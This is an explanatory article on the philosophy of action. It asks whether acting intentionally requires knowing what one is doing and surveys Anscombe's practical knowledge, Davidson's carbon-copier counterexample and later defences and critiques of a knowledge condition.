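# Does intentional action require knowing what one is doing?

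## What does it mean to act intentionally and to know what one is doing?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. One of its central concepts is intentional action, which means doing something on purpose. A clown who tumbles to amuse an audience does so intentionally, while a clumsy person who trips does not, even if the two falls look alike. The contrast comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Beddor and Pavese use it in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* to defend the view that the two differ partly because the clown knows what he is doing. They trace this view back to Aristotle. Its best-known form comes from the twentieth-century British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who used the term "practical knowledge" for the knowledge agents have of their own intentional actions without having to observe them. The American philosopher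 Donald Davidson thought the view was false and offered a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, philosophers long treated his counterexample as decisive, but several have recently contested it, and critics of the view have built new cases meant to avoid their objections.

Philosophers in this debate use "intentionally" and "knows" more exactly than people do in conversation, and those who think the two are linked disagree about what the link is.

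### One action, several descriptions

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gives the standard example, which dates from 1963. A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson held that the man need have done only one thing, which has four descriptions. The man wanted the light on, which explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, since he didn't know he was doing so. His action is therefore intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler".

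Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although the man behind the curtain is Polonius. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Anscombe's version of the point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. Davidson concluded that nobody can divide actions into intentional and unintentional ones, because Hamlet's thrust would belong to both groups. One has to ask whether the thrust is intentional as a killing of Polonius or as a killing of whoever is behind the curtain.

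Davidson also used descriptions to explain when something is a person's action at all. Suppose a man deliberately empties his cup, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee. He did not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it was his action because he did it intentionally under another description, "emptying the cup". If someone jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not his action, because he did not do it intentionally under any description.

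Some philosophers count actions differently. Alvin Goldman, for instance, would say that the man at the switch performed at least four. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, show that a knowledge condition, meaning any principle that makes some knowledge necessary for acting intentionally, can be stated under either way of counting. Philosophers who count many actions can say that a person who intentionally does something must know that they are doing it. Those who count one can say that an action is intentional under a description only if the agent knows of it under that description.

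Davidson accepted a much weaker requirement, that agents know what they are doing under some description, not necessarily the same one under which they do it intentionally. A woman who raises her arm contracts muscles she could not name and sets off events in her brain. She knows about these only as "whatever is needed to make my arm go up", and for Davidson that was enough. He thought it quite possible for a man to be doing something intentionally under one description without knowing that this description fits what he is doing, which defenders of the stronger views deny.

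### Intending, trying and succeeding

A person can intend to do something without having started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet. Trying begins when the person does something towards the goal, and it can fail. Someone who turns the wrong key in a lock has tried to open the door and has intentionally turned a key, but has not intentionally opened the door, because the door is still shut. Shepherd and Carter (2022) call "intentional action" a success term in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*.

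Intending to do something and then doing it is not enough to make the action intentional. A man may intend to skip breakfast and then skip it because he forgets about it. Adding an attempt is not enough either. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, mention a novice at darts who aims at the bullseye and hits it on the first throw. The novice intended to hit it, tried to and did, but most philosophers of action would not say that the novice hit it intentionally.

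Alfred Mele and Paul Moser give a more extreme case. Fred is in the control room of a nuclear reactor that is about to explode. Only a certain ten-digit code will shut it down, and Fred has no idea what the code is. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, and they are the right ones. If any ten digits were possible, his chance was one in ten billion. Fred intentionally typed ten digits, and he was trying to shut down the reactor, but he did not intentionally type the correct code. Philosophers often say that Fred and the novice lack control, the relation between agent and outcome that makes success more than luck, though they disagree about what control consists in. Control also seems to be missing when an intention causes its own fulfilment in the wrong way (a "deviant causal chain"), as when a man who means to knock over a glass is so upset by his plan that his hand shakes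 and knocks it over.

A person can also do something intentionally without having intended to do it. The encyclopedia's article on intention adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern finds out that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. He does not want to harm anyone and is only doing his job, but he poisons the inhabitants intentionally. Michael Bratman, who developed an influential theory of intentions as plans, argued for a similar conclusion. Suppose someone tries for two goals at once, knowing that they can achieve only one, and achieves one of them intentionally. If this required intending to achieve that goal, the person must have intended to achieve the other as well, since they treated the two alike, and so had plans that they knew could not both succeed. Bratman thought it more plausible that the person intended only to try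 for each. Hugh McCann replied that this adds intention-like states unnecessarily. If Bratman is right, we cannot automatically infer what people must know to do something intentionally from what they must believe or know to intend it.

### Knowledge, safety and know-how

To know that something is so, a person must believe it, and it must be true. A lucky guess can satisfy both requirements, so philosophers have usually added that the person needs good grounds, or justification. For some time a number of them defined knowledge by these three requirements, but Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that they are not sufficient.

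In one of Gettier's two examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he has not counted those. Philosophers call a belief "Gettiered" when it is justified but true only by luck.

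A common diagnosis is that Smith could too easily have been wrong. If he had had only nine coins in his own pocket, he would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, and it would have been false. Philosophers say that his belief is not safe. On the definition that Shepherd and Carter take from Duncan Pritchard, a belief is safe if it is still true in most similar situations in which the person forms it in the same way. The idea also applies to beliefs about one's own actions. If Fred had become convinced, while typing, that he was entering the right code, his belief would have been true but very unsafe, because in nearly every similar situation he would have thought of other digits. Timothy Williamson's related principle is stricter and requires that what a person knows about their own condition hold in all nearby cases, not just most of them. Shepherd and Carter note that a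 few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires safety at all.

A person can know something without having it consciously in mind. Beddor and Pavese allow that a skilled athlete may be only implicitly aware of the movements she makes and still know that she is making them. If knowledge required conscious awareness, a knowledge condition on intentional action would clearly fail, because people do so much intentionally while thinking of something else.

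Pavese and colleagues describe know-how, such as knowing how to swim or tumble, as the expertise that guides skilled performance. Philosophers have long disputed whether it consists in knowing facts. Some hold that to know how to swim is to know, of certain movements of the arms and legs, that they are a way to swim. Others hold that it is a skill or ability, which a person can have whatever they know about how it works. If know-how consists in knowing facts, then the kind of luck that prevents Smith from knowing who has ten coins in Gettier's example should also be able to prevent someone from knowing how to do something. Some philosophers who have considered such cases say that this kind of luck does not prevent know-how.

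### Three versions of the knowledge condition

Anscombe gives the example of sawing a plank. If we asked a woman sawing a plank what she was doing, it would be odd for her to answer that she did not know she was sawing one. Philosophers have drawn at least three different principles from observations like this.

| Principle | Statement | What the woman sawing the plank must know |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Knowledge Principle | Whoever is intentionally doing something knows that they are intentionally doing it. | That she is intentionally sawing a plank |
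| Epistemic Condition | Whoever does something intentionally knows that they are doing it, in virtue of knowing how to do it. | That she is sawing a plank, where this knowledge comes from her knowing how to saw |
| Knowledge Hypothesis | Knowledge of the means to the goal partly explains intentional action; on the strict reading, such knowledge is necessary. | That drawing the saw back and forth in a certain way is a means of cutting the plank |

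The wording of the Practical Knowledge Principle comes from Juan Piñeros Glasscock, who stated it in order to refute it. The principle applies to an action under a description. If the plank belongs to a neighbour and the woman thinks it is her own, she is not intentionally sawing her neighbour's plank, so the principle does not require her to know that she is doing so. It also applies to actions in progress. Someone can be crossing a road even if a car hits them after the first step and they never reach the other side. Similarly, the woman can know that she is sawing through the plank even if the blade snaps halfway.

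Beddor and Pavese propose the Epistemic Condition as a replacement. It is less demanding in that the woman need not know whether her sawing is intentional, but more specific in that it matters where her knowledge comes from. The clumsy person in Ryle's example may well realise mid-fall that he is tumbling, but he does not satisfy the condition because he does not know this through exercising knowledge of how to tumble.

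Pavese and colleagues put forward the Knowledge Hypothesis, in which the relevant knowledge is about the method, not the performance. They illustrate it with a case from Katherine Hawley, in which Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes she can do so by smoking. Joe does get annoyed, but at the way she taps on her cigarette box whenever she smokes. Susie does not annoy Joe intentionally, and a plausible explanation is that she does not know what annoys him. As worded, the hypothesis is only that such knowledge is part of the explanation, which might leave room for exceptions. But Pavese and colleagues also write that intentional action "requires" knowledge of how to achieve one's goal, and a single counterexample would refute this strict reading. They set aside the simplest actions, such as lifting a finger, for which there may be no means to know about.

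Epistemologists also use "knowledge-action principle" for a different claim, that one should rely on a proposition in deciding what to do only if one knows it. Hawthorne and Stanley defend this claim in *Knowledge and Action*, where they call it the "Action-Knowledge Principle".

Since the three principles concern knowledge of different things, an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, Piñeros Glasscock imagines an agent whose action changes so gradually from success to failure that at some point the agent must be acting intentionally without knowing it. Beddor and Pavese accept that this argument refutes the Practical Knowledge Principle but keep the Epistemic Condition, since knowing that one is sawing is different from knowing that one is sawing intentionally. They show that the argument fails against this weaker principle unless one also assumes that some actions can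 only be done intentionally.

Suppose the woman is so deep in thought that she has lost all track of what her arms are doing. If she is still sawing intentionally, then both the Practical Knowledge Principle and the Epistemic Condition are false. The Knowledge Hypothesis is unaffected, because she still knows how planks get cut. Pavese and colleagues make the same point about swimming. Their hypothesis requires a person who swims intentionally to know what movements to make, but not to know, at that moment, that they are swimming.

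Several philosophers, including Kieran Setiya and Yuri Cath, object to the Knowledge Hypothesis because they think a person can act intentionally on a Gettiered belief about the means. If they are right, the strict hypothesis is false, but the Practical Knowledge Principle is threatened only if the person also fails to know what they are doing. Whether the Epistemic Condition is threatened depends on what know-how is. If knowing how to saw a plank consists in knowing that a certain method will cut it, then a woman with only a Gettiered belief about her method does not know how to saw the plank. If she still saws it intentionally, the Epistemic Condition is false as well. If know-how is instead a skill that can exist without such knowledge, she may still know how to saw the plank.

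## Why think that acting intentionally requires knowing it?

The remark about sawing a plank comes from Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), where it is part of a method for identifying intentional actions. Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reasons. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* illustrates the method with Vashti, who is moving her hand downward. Asked why, she answers that she is cracking an egg. Asked why she is doing that, she says she is making a soufflé, and that it is for her daughter's breakfast. Each answer gives another description under which she is acting intentionally, and the descriptions form a series of means and ends.

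A person can also reject the question "Why?" Someone who jumps when a friend shouts "boo" can name the cause of the jump but had no reason for it. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" also had no reason, at least under that description. Vashti could hardly be cracking an egg to make a soufflé if she didn't know she was cracking it. Answering "No reason, I just felt like it" doesn't reject the question, because Anscombe allowed that people sometimes act intentionally for no further reason.

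This is better evidence that acting intentionally rules out complete ignorance of what one is doing than that it requires knowledge. A woman with a blunt saw might answer, "I think I'm cutting it, but I can't tell yet", and then explain what she wants the plank for. She hasn't rejected the question, though she doesn't claim to know that she is cutting the plank. To argue that agents need knowledge, and not just some idea of what they are doing, Anscombe's followers rely on her account of the special knowledge agents have and, more recently, on an argument about what it is for an action to be under way.

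### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe began with the position of one's limbs. People can usually say whether their knee is bent without looking at it or working it out from a tingle in it. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the idea to Anscombe's mentor Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noticed that he could describe exactly how his finger was swinging while feeling almost nothing in it. Anscombe counted this as knowledge, not just an ability to say something, because people can be wrong about the position of their limbs. She then extended the idea of knowledge without observation to what people are intentionally doing.

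The required knowledge must be of a particular kind, because someone can know they are doing something without doing it intentionally. Russell, in *Acting as a Reason*, imagines someone who sits on a phone and unwittingly dials a friend's number. When the caller hears the ringing, they come to know that they are making a call, but they are still not making it intentionally. They learned of the call as a bystander might have, and it would have gone ahead whether or not they knew about it.

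Hanna Pickard has suggested that agents know what they are doing through their inner sense of their own bodies. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, objects that such feedback takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, but a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she starts. Bodily sense also gives people knowledge of their limbs, whereas Anscombe wanted to explain how they know that they are opening a window or painting a wall.

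Anscombe saw that it is difficult to explain how a man who is intentionally painting a wall yellow can know that he is doing so without looking to see what colour is appearing on the wall. She refused to say that he knows without observation only how he is moving the brush, and finds out by looking that the wall is turning yellow. Opening a window, she argued, is nothing but making certain movements with a certain result, so someone who knows that they are opening it knows that the result is coming about. According to Özaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (2016), Anscombe thought that if the painter's non-observational knowledge covered only his arm movements, those movements would be all he did, and the yellow wall would be only a consequence of them. But on her view, the painter and an onlooker know the same event in two independent ways, even though it happens outside the painter's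 body, where observation seems to be the only way to find out about it.

### Practical and speculative knowledge

Anscombe thought the puzzle arises only if all knowledge is what she called "speculative", or drawn from the thing known. She compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes by following the shopper and writing down what goes into the basket. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because it is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe took from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas.

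Anscombe's main example is a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He cannot see the site and gets no reports, but he has a superhuman imagination and settles every detail in the right order. Anscombe held that he can say what the house is like. An obvious objection is that he can do so only if the workers have obeyed him. She answered with a simpler case, in which she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. Asked what she was writing, she saw no reason to add "if my intention is getting executed" to "this is what I am writing". On Özaltun's reading, the cautious answer would make the agent someone who imagines a scene that, by luck, matches the world.

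Chalk can break and workers can disobey. Anscombe borrowed a remark from the ancient philosopher Theophrastus, that in such cases "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". Özaltun adds that this does not give the writer knowledge of words that never appeared. If the chalk leaves no mark, she isn't writing, so she doesn't know that she is. Her mistake is peculiar only in that it did not come from misreading evidence.

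Anscombe accepted that people, painters included, normally use their senses the whole time they are doing something. In a passage that Haase quotes in *Knowing What I Have Done*, she classed what they learn this way as speculative. Schwenkler disagrees, because he thinks an agent's knowledge can rest on perception and still be practical, provided that it helps to bring about what it represents. A painter who watches the colour spread and places the next stroke accordingly would meet this condition. This account of painting is more believable than one that treats the painter's eyes as irrelevant, but it weakens the case for a knowledge condition, because a painter whose knowledge depends on seeing the wall might lose it in poor light and go on painting.

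### In what sense is the knowledge a cause?

Philosophers disagree about what Aquinas's phrase means. The most familiar way for a thought to cause an action is to set it going, as what philosophers call an efficient cause. Thomas Hobbes described this in the seventeenth century when he called imagination the first inner beginning of all voluntary motion. Several of Anscombe's interpreters, including Richard Moran, Rosalind Hursthouse and Newstead, think she meant a formal cause instead, which is Aristotle's term for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. On this reading, Vashti's movements are the making of a soufflé only because she understands them as steps towards one, just as chalk marks are a sentence only because they mean something. Someone could move the same way while making an omelette. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) puts the idea in more modern terms, describing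 an intention as the control structure of the action itself rather than a separate mental item added to the movements.

If the formal reading is right, the knowledge condition follows almost immediately, because without the knowledge there would be no action of that description. Schwenkler finds this reading incomplete. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of leaves blown about by the wind that think "now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way". Their thoughts fit their movements, but only the wind moves them. A person's practical knowledge must affect how the body moves, not only how we may describe the movement. Schwenkler therefore adds Aquinas's idea that practical knowledge aims at producing its object and guides the agent in producing it. In the chapter *Practical Knowledge* of his guide to *Intention*, he argues that Anscombe meant both kinds of cause. Setiya, in *Anscombe on Practical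 Knowledge* (2016), reads her more narrowly. He thinks that practical knowledge is only sometimes the cause of what it understands, and that it can also be knowledge of what one will do or has done.

The formal reading also does not show that an agent's understanding of her action must be knowledge. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing organises her movements, but it might do so just as well if it fell short of knowledge. Schwenkler concludes that it sometimes does fall short. Aquinas developed his account for God, whose creating depends on nothing outside him, while human beings work with eggs, chalk and paint that may not behave as expected. Newstead considers a similar objection, that knowing one's reasons for an action is not yet knowing that one is performing it. Newstead replies that people's reasons reliably lead them to act and that knowledge can be fallible. This would show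 that agents know what they are doing most of the time, but the knowledge condition requires them to know it whenever they act intentionally.

### The argument from unfinished processes

Michael Thompson, Will Small and Ben Wolfson have defended the condition more systematically, starting from the grammar of "is doing". In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock reconstructs an argument found in Small and Wolfson, then criticises it.

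A person can be crossing a road without reaching the other side, and a stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if someone stops it halfway. So "is doing" does not entail "has done" or "will have done". But they are connected. If someone at the top flicks the stone just hard enough to move it a few centimetres, it is not rolling to the bottom of the hill. On this view, the difference is that the first stone would have reached the bottom if nothing had interfered. In general, something is in the process of doing a thing only if completing it would be no accident.

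When someone acts intentionally, their own plan is what makes it no accident that they finish. Suppose Ann is walking to the corner so that she can turn left and get to the store. Her plan determines what would count as an interruption. She must also know how to carry it out, or her arrival would be luck. Wolfson argues that no weaker condition is enough. If a man shoots at one person and the noise gives another a fatal heart attack, he has not intentionally killed the second person, even if he wanted to kill someone by shooting, because he did not bring about that death by carrying out his plan.

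The argument must still show that Ann knows what she is doing. Since she is following a plan for getting to the store, she represents herself as walking there. Small takes this representation to be a belief, while Wolfson seems committed only to the claim that it puts her in a position to form one. The belief is true, since she is walking to the store. Its truth is no accident, because the know-how that would get her there if nothing interfered also makes it the case that she is on her way. A belief that is non-accidentally true looks like knowledge. So Ann knows that she is walking to the store, and the same reasoning applies to anyone doing anything intentionally.

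The argument supports the Epistemic Condition more directly than the Practical Knowledge Principle. Ann believes that she is walking to the store, and she knows this because she knows how to get there. To establish the stronger principle, the argument needs the further premise that she represents her walking as intentional.

Because the view concerns unfinished action, it is less demanding than it may sound. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, points out that someone can be driving to a friend's house, and know it, even while taking a wrong turn. A painter whose first coat comes out patchy can still know that he is painting the wall yellow, since he will go over it again. Thompson and Small use this point to answer Davidson's carbon copier counterexample, in which a man doubts that he is succeeding. But if the painter's tin contains white paint, he is not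 painting the wall yellow, whatever he intends. Similarly, as Piñeros Glasscock says, nobody can be crossing a road in a desert when the nearest road is many kilometres away.

Kirley thinks that Thompson and Small have misjudged which successes are accidental. He describes a game in which a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless that number comes up. The player wins five times out of six and would not be surprised to win, but winning is still luck. A dancer, by contrast, may have performed a difficult move in practice but be so nervous at the recital that she greatly overestimates her chance of getting it wrong. If she gets it right, she may be surprised, but her success is not luck, because she knows how to do the move. Kirley concludes that her know-how makes her success intentional, and that she can exercise it with very little confidence that she will succeed.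 If he is right, we cannot so easily infer that she believes she is doing the move from the fact that her success is no accident. A defender of the argument could reply that the dancer knows she is performing the routine and doubts only whether she will finish it properly. This reply is more convincing for a long routine, in which she can recover from a mistake, than for a single move.

### Is a belief that is true by no accident always knowledge?

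Piñeros Glasscock is willing to grant everything in the argument except the last step, and compares action with perception. To see something, a person must have an experience that matches it, and the match must not be accidental. In Paul Grice's example, a man seems to see a pillar in front of him. There is a pillar there, but a mirror hides it and reflects another just like it. He does not see the pillar in front of him, because it has no effect on how things look to him.

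Someone can nevertheless see something without knowing that it is there. Suppose a man happens to look at the only real barn in a field full of fake ones. He knows nothing of the fakes and thinks, "That's a barn". He sees the barn, and his experience matches it in the way that perception requires. But he could easily have looked at a fake and thought the same thing, so many philosophers deny that he knows there is a barn in front of him.

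Piñeros Glasscock adapts Anscombe's building project into a similar case. An electrician who is skilled and perfectly obedient carries out the director's orders. All the other workers are disobedient or incompetent, and nothing the director tells them to do gets done. The director's beliefs about the wiring are true because his orders are taking effect. But he forms beliefs about the plumbing and the roof in the same way, and those are false. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that the director does not know that the wiring is going in, although he is intentionally having it put in.

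If this is right, the argument relies on two ways something can be "no accident". The director's success is no accident because his plan and the electrician's skill explain it. But his belief is not safe, because he could easily have formed a similar one that was false. Know-how guarantees the success, but it guarantees a safe belief only if the agent's surroundings are also favourable.

One might object that barns exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while an intentional action depends on the agent's own mind, so agents cannot be misled about it in this way. Piñeros Glasscock replies that agents have special authority only over what they intend. The director has no such authority over whether his workers obey, nor does the painter over what is in the tin. A more promising objection is to deny that the man in the field lacks knowledge. Piñeros Glasscock acknowledges experiments suggesting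 that intuitions about fake barns are less secure than philosophers once supposed, but he still sees good reasons to trust those intuitions. Anyone who rejects them can keep the last step of the argument, but must accept a weaker account of what separates knowledge from luck.

Piñeros Glasscock still suggests that action and knowledge are connected, because the will may have the function of giving us practical knowledge, just as perception has the function of giving us knowledge of our surroundings. Someone who acts intentionally without knowing it would then be like the man among the fake barns, whose eyesight works properly but who happens to be in a bad place to use it.

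### Intentions as beliefs

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, Thompson holds that intending is not a mental state, and that someone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it. Cognitivists about intention treat it as a mental state and try to use it to explain the agent's knowledge. In the simple version that Russell describes, to intend to do something is to believe that one is doing it or, for plans, that one is going to do it. On this view, anyone who acts on an intention has a belief about what they are doing. The belief comes from considering what to do rather than from observation, because that is how people form intentions. It also helps produce the action, as intentions do.

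Grice objected that this seems to make every intention wishful thinking. Before someone raises her arm, she has little evidence that she is raising it. If she forms the belief because she wants it to be true, she is doing something we normally criticise. David Velleman answered that the belief makes itself true. Once she believes that she is raising her arm, the belief causes the arm to rise, and having the belief is evidence that the arm is rising. Rae Langton objected that this is still a leap of faith, since the person does not yet have that evidence when she forms the belief.

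Kieran Setiya appeals to know-how instead. He argues that someone who knows how to bake bread is entitled to form the belief that they are baking it without first collecting evidence. Russell doubts this, because it seems rational to intend to dance the tango at one's wedding before learning how. Sarah Paul adds that a person who knows how to do either of two incompatible things cannot tell from her know-how which one she is doing. That depends on which one she prefers, and preferring something to be true is not normally a good reason for believing it. Paul thinks that intentions are not beliefs, and that agents infer what they are doing from their intentions and what they know about their abilities and circumstances. On her view, knowledge often accompanies intentional action but is not necessary for it.

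Other philosophers say that agents have a default right, or entitlement, to assume that they are carrying out their intentions. In Newstead's version, adapted from Christopher Peacocke, this entitlement works like our right to trust our eyes. It lapses if there is reason for doubt, as when someone has recently been paralysed. Lam (2026) argues in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge* that the main argument for this approach neither proves that agents have such an entitlement nor explains how they get it.

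Even if cognitivists can solve these problems, their theory directly gives them only a belief, which can be false, unjustified or true by luck. They also need to assume that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, which Bratman denied. Like many others, Velleman and Setiya think cases such as Davidson's show that the Practical Knowledge Principle is too strong, and they look for a weaker attitude that preserves what was right in it. For Velleman this is belief. (He first said that intentions are beliefs, and later withdrew that formulation without changing the substance of his view.) But even belief may be too strong a requirement. In Russell's example, someone intends to be putting on makeup properly with their eyes closed but, knowing how hard this is, does not believe that they are managing it. Setiya's considered view requires only an increase in confidence, so it allows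 for this case as long as the person is more confident that they are putting the makeup on properly than they would be if they did not intend to.

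## Can someone intentionally do what they doubt, or do not notice, they are doing?

Davidson's counterexample concerns a man making carbon copies. Before photocopiers, people could copy a document while writing it by putting inked carbon paper between ordinary sheets, so that the pressure of the pen marked the sheets below. The thicker the stack, the harder it was to mark the bottom sheet. Davidson's man presses heavily on the top sheet, intending to make ten legible copies, and has no idea whether the pressure is reaching the tenth. It is, and Davidson thought it certain that the man is making ten copies intentionally. If he was right, the Practical Knowledge Principle and the Epistemic Condition are both false, because both require the man to know that he is making ten copies. The example is a weaker objection to the Knowledge Hypothesis, because the man knows that pressing hard is how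 one makes carbon copies and may also know that he has a fair chance of making ten.

### What Davidson used the example for

The example appears in two of the papers in *Essays on Actions and Events*, though in "Agency" it is only a remark in brackets. Roderick Chisholm had suggested that a man who moves his finger makes certain events happen in his brain, but that this is not something he does. Davidson took Chisholm's reason to be that the man doesn't know about these events. He replied that a man can even do something intentionally without knowing it, as the copier does when he knows only that he is trying, so a man can certainly do something without knowing it.

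Davidson then stated his own weaker requirement, that agents know what they are doing under some description. The copier meets it because he knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and for Davidson these are descriptions of the same action as "making ten copies". The requirement therefore depends on Davidson's way of counting actions. Goldman would count pressing hard and making ten copies as two actions, so for him knowing about the first is not a way of knowing about the second. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements* (2016), adds that we have no clear account of when two descriptions apply to the same action, and that Davidson later withdrew his early view on the matter.

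In "Intending", Davidson used the copier to attack the view, held by Grice and Gilbert Harman, that anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it. His first example was a man who writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death that it will work. Someone might object that the man cannot already be providing for his children's future welfare, so Davidson added the copier, whose copies are appearing as he writes. In this version the copier does not even "believe with any confidence" that he is succeeding, so the example also counts against Velleman's view that agents must at least believe they are doing what they intend. Davidson admitted that the example does not strictly prove anything about intentions for the future, but if a man can doubt whether he is now doing what he intends, he can surely doubt whether he will do it.

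One response is that the copier intends only to try to make ten copies. Davidson thought it more natural to say that the copier is trying to make them and intends to make them. He also discussed a conversation invented by Grice, in which a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then mentions that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison. Davidson answered that the man might also change his mind, or something else might prevent him, and if he had to mention every such possibility he would say almost nothing. People who announce an intention usually entitle others to count on them, so it is misleading to announce one while hiding serious doubts. Davidson took this to be a rule about announcing intentions, which does not show that one cannot intend to do what one doubts one will do.

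### One attempt or several

Davidson did not say what the copier will do if the tenth sheet turns out blank. Thompson and Small think everything depends on this. They distinguish two versions of the case, which Kirley calls Mundane Copier and Desperate Copier.

In the mundane version, the man can check his work and write again. Suppose the pressure reaches only as far as the seventh sheet. He removes the seven good copies and writes again on a stack of three, which gives him ten copies. During the first round he did not know that the pen was marking all ten sheets, since it was not. But he did know that he was making ten copies, in the way that a person on a long walk knows that they are walking to the next town. As Small points out, the man can conclude from the three blank sheets that he has not finished, but not that he has failed. Thompson and Small conclude that he makes the copies intentionally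 and knows throughout that he is making them.

In the desperate version, the man has only one chance, so he is making ten copies only if the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. Since he cannot tell whether it is, Thompson and Small agree that he does not know that he is making ten copies. But they deny that he is making them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win and wins. Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile, and doubts that the man can even intend to make all ten copies at once, since he can only try and hope.

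Kirley explains why it is tempting to compare the desperate copier to a lottery player. Neither the lottery player nor the mundane copier knows that what he is doing at the moment will be enough, so this lack of knowledge cannot be what makes the lottery player's success lucky. The difference seems to be that the lottery player, like the desperate copier, also knows that he has nothing else to fall back on.

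Many people would still say that the desperate copier made his copies on purpose, and Piñeros Glasscock reports that this was the usual answer in surveys he ran on similar cases. Thompson does not object to people talking this way, but he thinks Anscombe's book is not about such successes. Wolfson accepts that on his view people do fewer things intentionally than most of us suppose. Piñeros Glasscock compares their position to a common one in epistemology. Some people find it natural to say, in certain odd cases, that a person knows something without believing it. Many philosophers still hold that knowledge requires belief, because they have strong general reasons to think so and regard the odd cases as marginal.

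This defence works only if single attempts are marginal. In the cases Thompson and Small treat as central, people can notice mistakes and correct them. But someone who jumps over a stream or catches a falling glass also has only one chance, and we would normally say they did it intentionally. Shepherd and Carter think sport is full of such cases, including some in which even the best players often fail.

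Shepherd and Carter also find a tension in Thompson's reply. He says that practical knowledge is about what is in progress, and that it would still have been knowledge if a bomb had stopped the action halfway. If the outcome does not matter, it is hard to see why the copier's poor prospects should count against him. One could say that the copier knows he is making ten copies whatever happens to the tenth sheet. Shepherd and Carter reject this, partly because nobody can know that they are doing something if they are not doing it, as Kim Frost argues from Anscombe's blackboard example. Thompson therefore has to connect what a person is now doing to their chance of success, and say how good that chance must be.

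Schwenkler thinks that knowing what one is doing requires a better chance of success than doing it intentionally does. Shepherd and Carter quote his description of a person in an "unfavorable situation", where there is a significant likelihood that the attempt will go wrong. Such a person may be reliable enough to do the thing intentionally but not to know that they are doing it. Schwenkler concludes that Anscombe's principle has exceptions, though he thinks they are very unusual and that the spirit of the principle survives.

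### Does the copier need to know the future?

Stathopoulos defends Anscombe differently. He doubts that the copier case is a clear counterexample, because people who consider it without a theory in mind could reasonably disagree about whether the copier acts intentionally. He thinks the example persuades philosophers because it suggests a more general argument.

To find this argument, he compares actions that produce convincing examples of Davidson's kind with actions that do not. It is easy to imagine someone who is intentionally winning a race while blindfolded, or outliving an enemy, without knowing it. It is much harder to imagine someone who is intentionally pushing a stroller, cutting a strawberry in half or building a helicopter without knowing it. The difference is not one of difficulty, since building a helicopter is hard. But a person can be building a helicopter that never gets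 built, whereas nobody is outliving an enemy who will in fact die after them. Stathopoulos uses the word "achievements" for things that a person can be doing only if they will later have done them. He counts making ten copies as an achievement. The argument then has two premises:

1. Some of the things a person can do intentionally are achievements, and to know that one is doing one of these, one must know that one will succeed.
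2. A person can do any of these things intentionally without knowing that they will succeed.

It follows that a person can do some things intentionally without knowing they are doing them. Stathopoulos thinks a follower of Anscombe can reasonably reject either premise.

The way to reject the first premise is to deny that anyone intentionally does achievements, such as winning a race. Ryle noted that it makes sense to ask how long a race lasted, but not how long the win lasted. If winning takes no time, and everything people do intentionally takes time, then nobody wins intentionally. The runner intentionally takes part in the race, perhaps ferociously, and may win as a result. Stathopoulos thinks this description is at least as natural as saying that she is intentionally winning. But the view has a serious drawback if we apply it consistently, because we could no longer distinguish a champion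 who wins as planned from a straggler who wins because everyone else falls over. Neither would have won intentionally, although the champion's victory seems to be no accident.

One can reject the second premise by holding that anyone who performs an achievement intentionally knows that they will succeed. Setiya points out that it is odd to intend to do what one thinks one will end up doing no matter what, but Stathopoulos sees nothing odd about intending to do what one simply expects to do. This shows that someone could intentionally make ten copies while knowing that all ten will be legible, but not that everyone who makes them intentionally must know this. Davidson describes his man as lacking this knowledge, so Stathopoulos would have to say, with Thompson and Small, that the man is not making the copies intentionally. He does not argue for this independently, because he aims only to show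 that Davidson has not refuted Anscombe.

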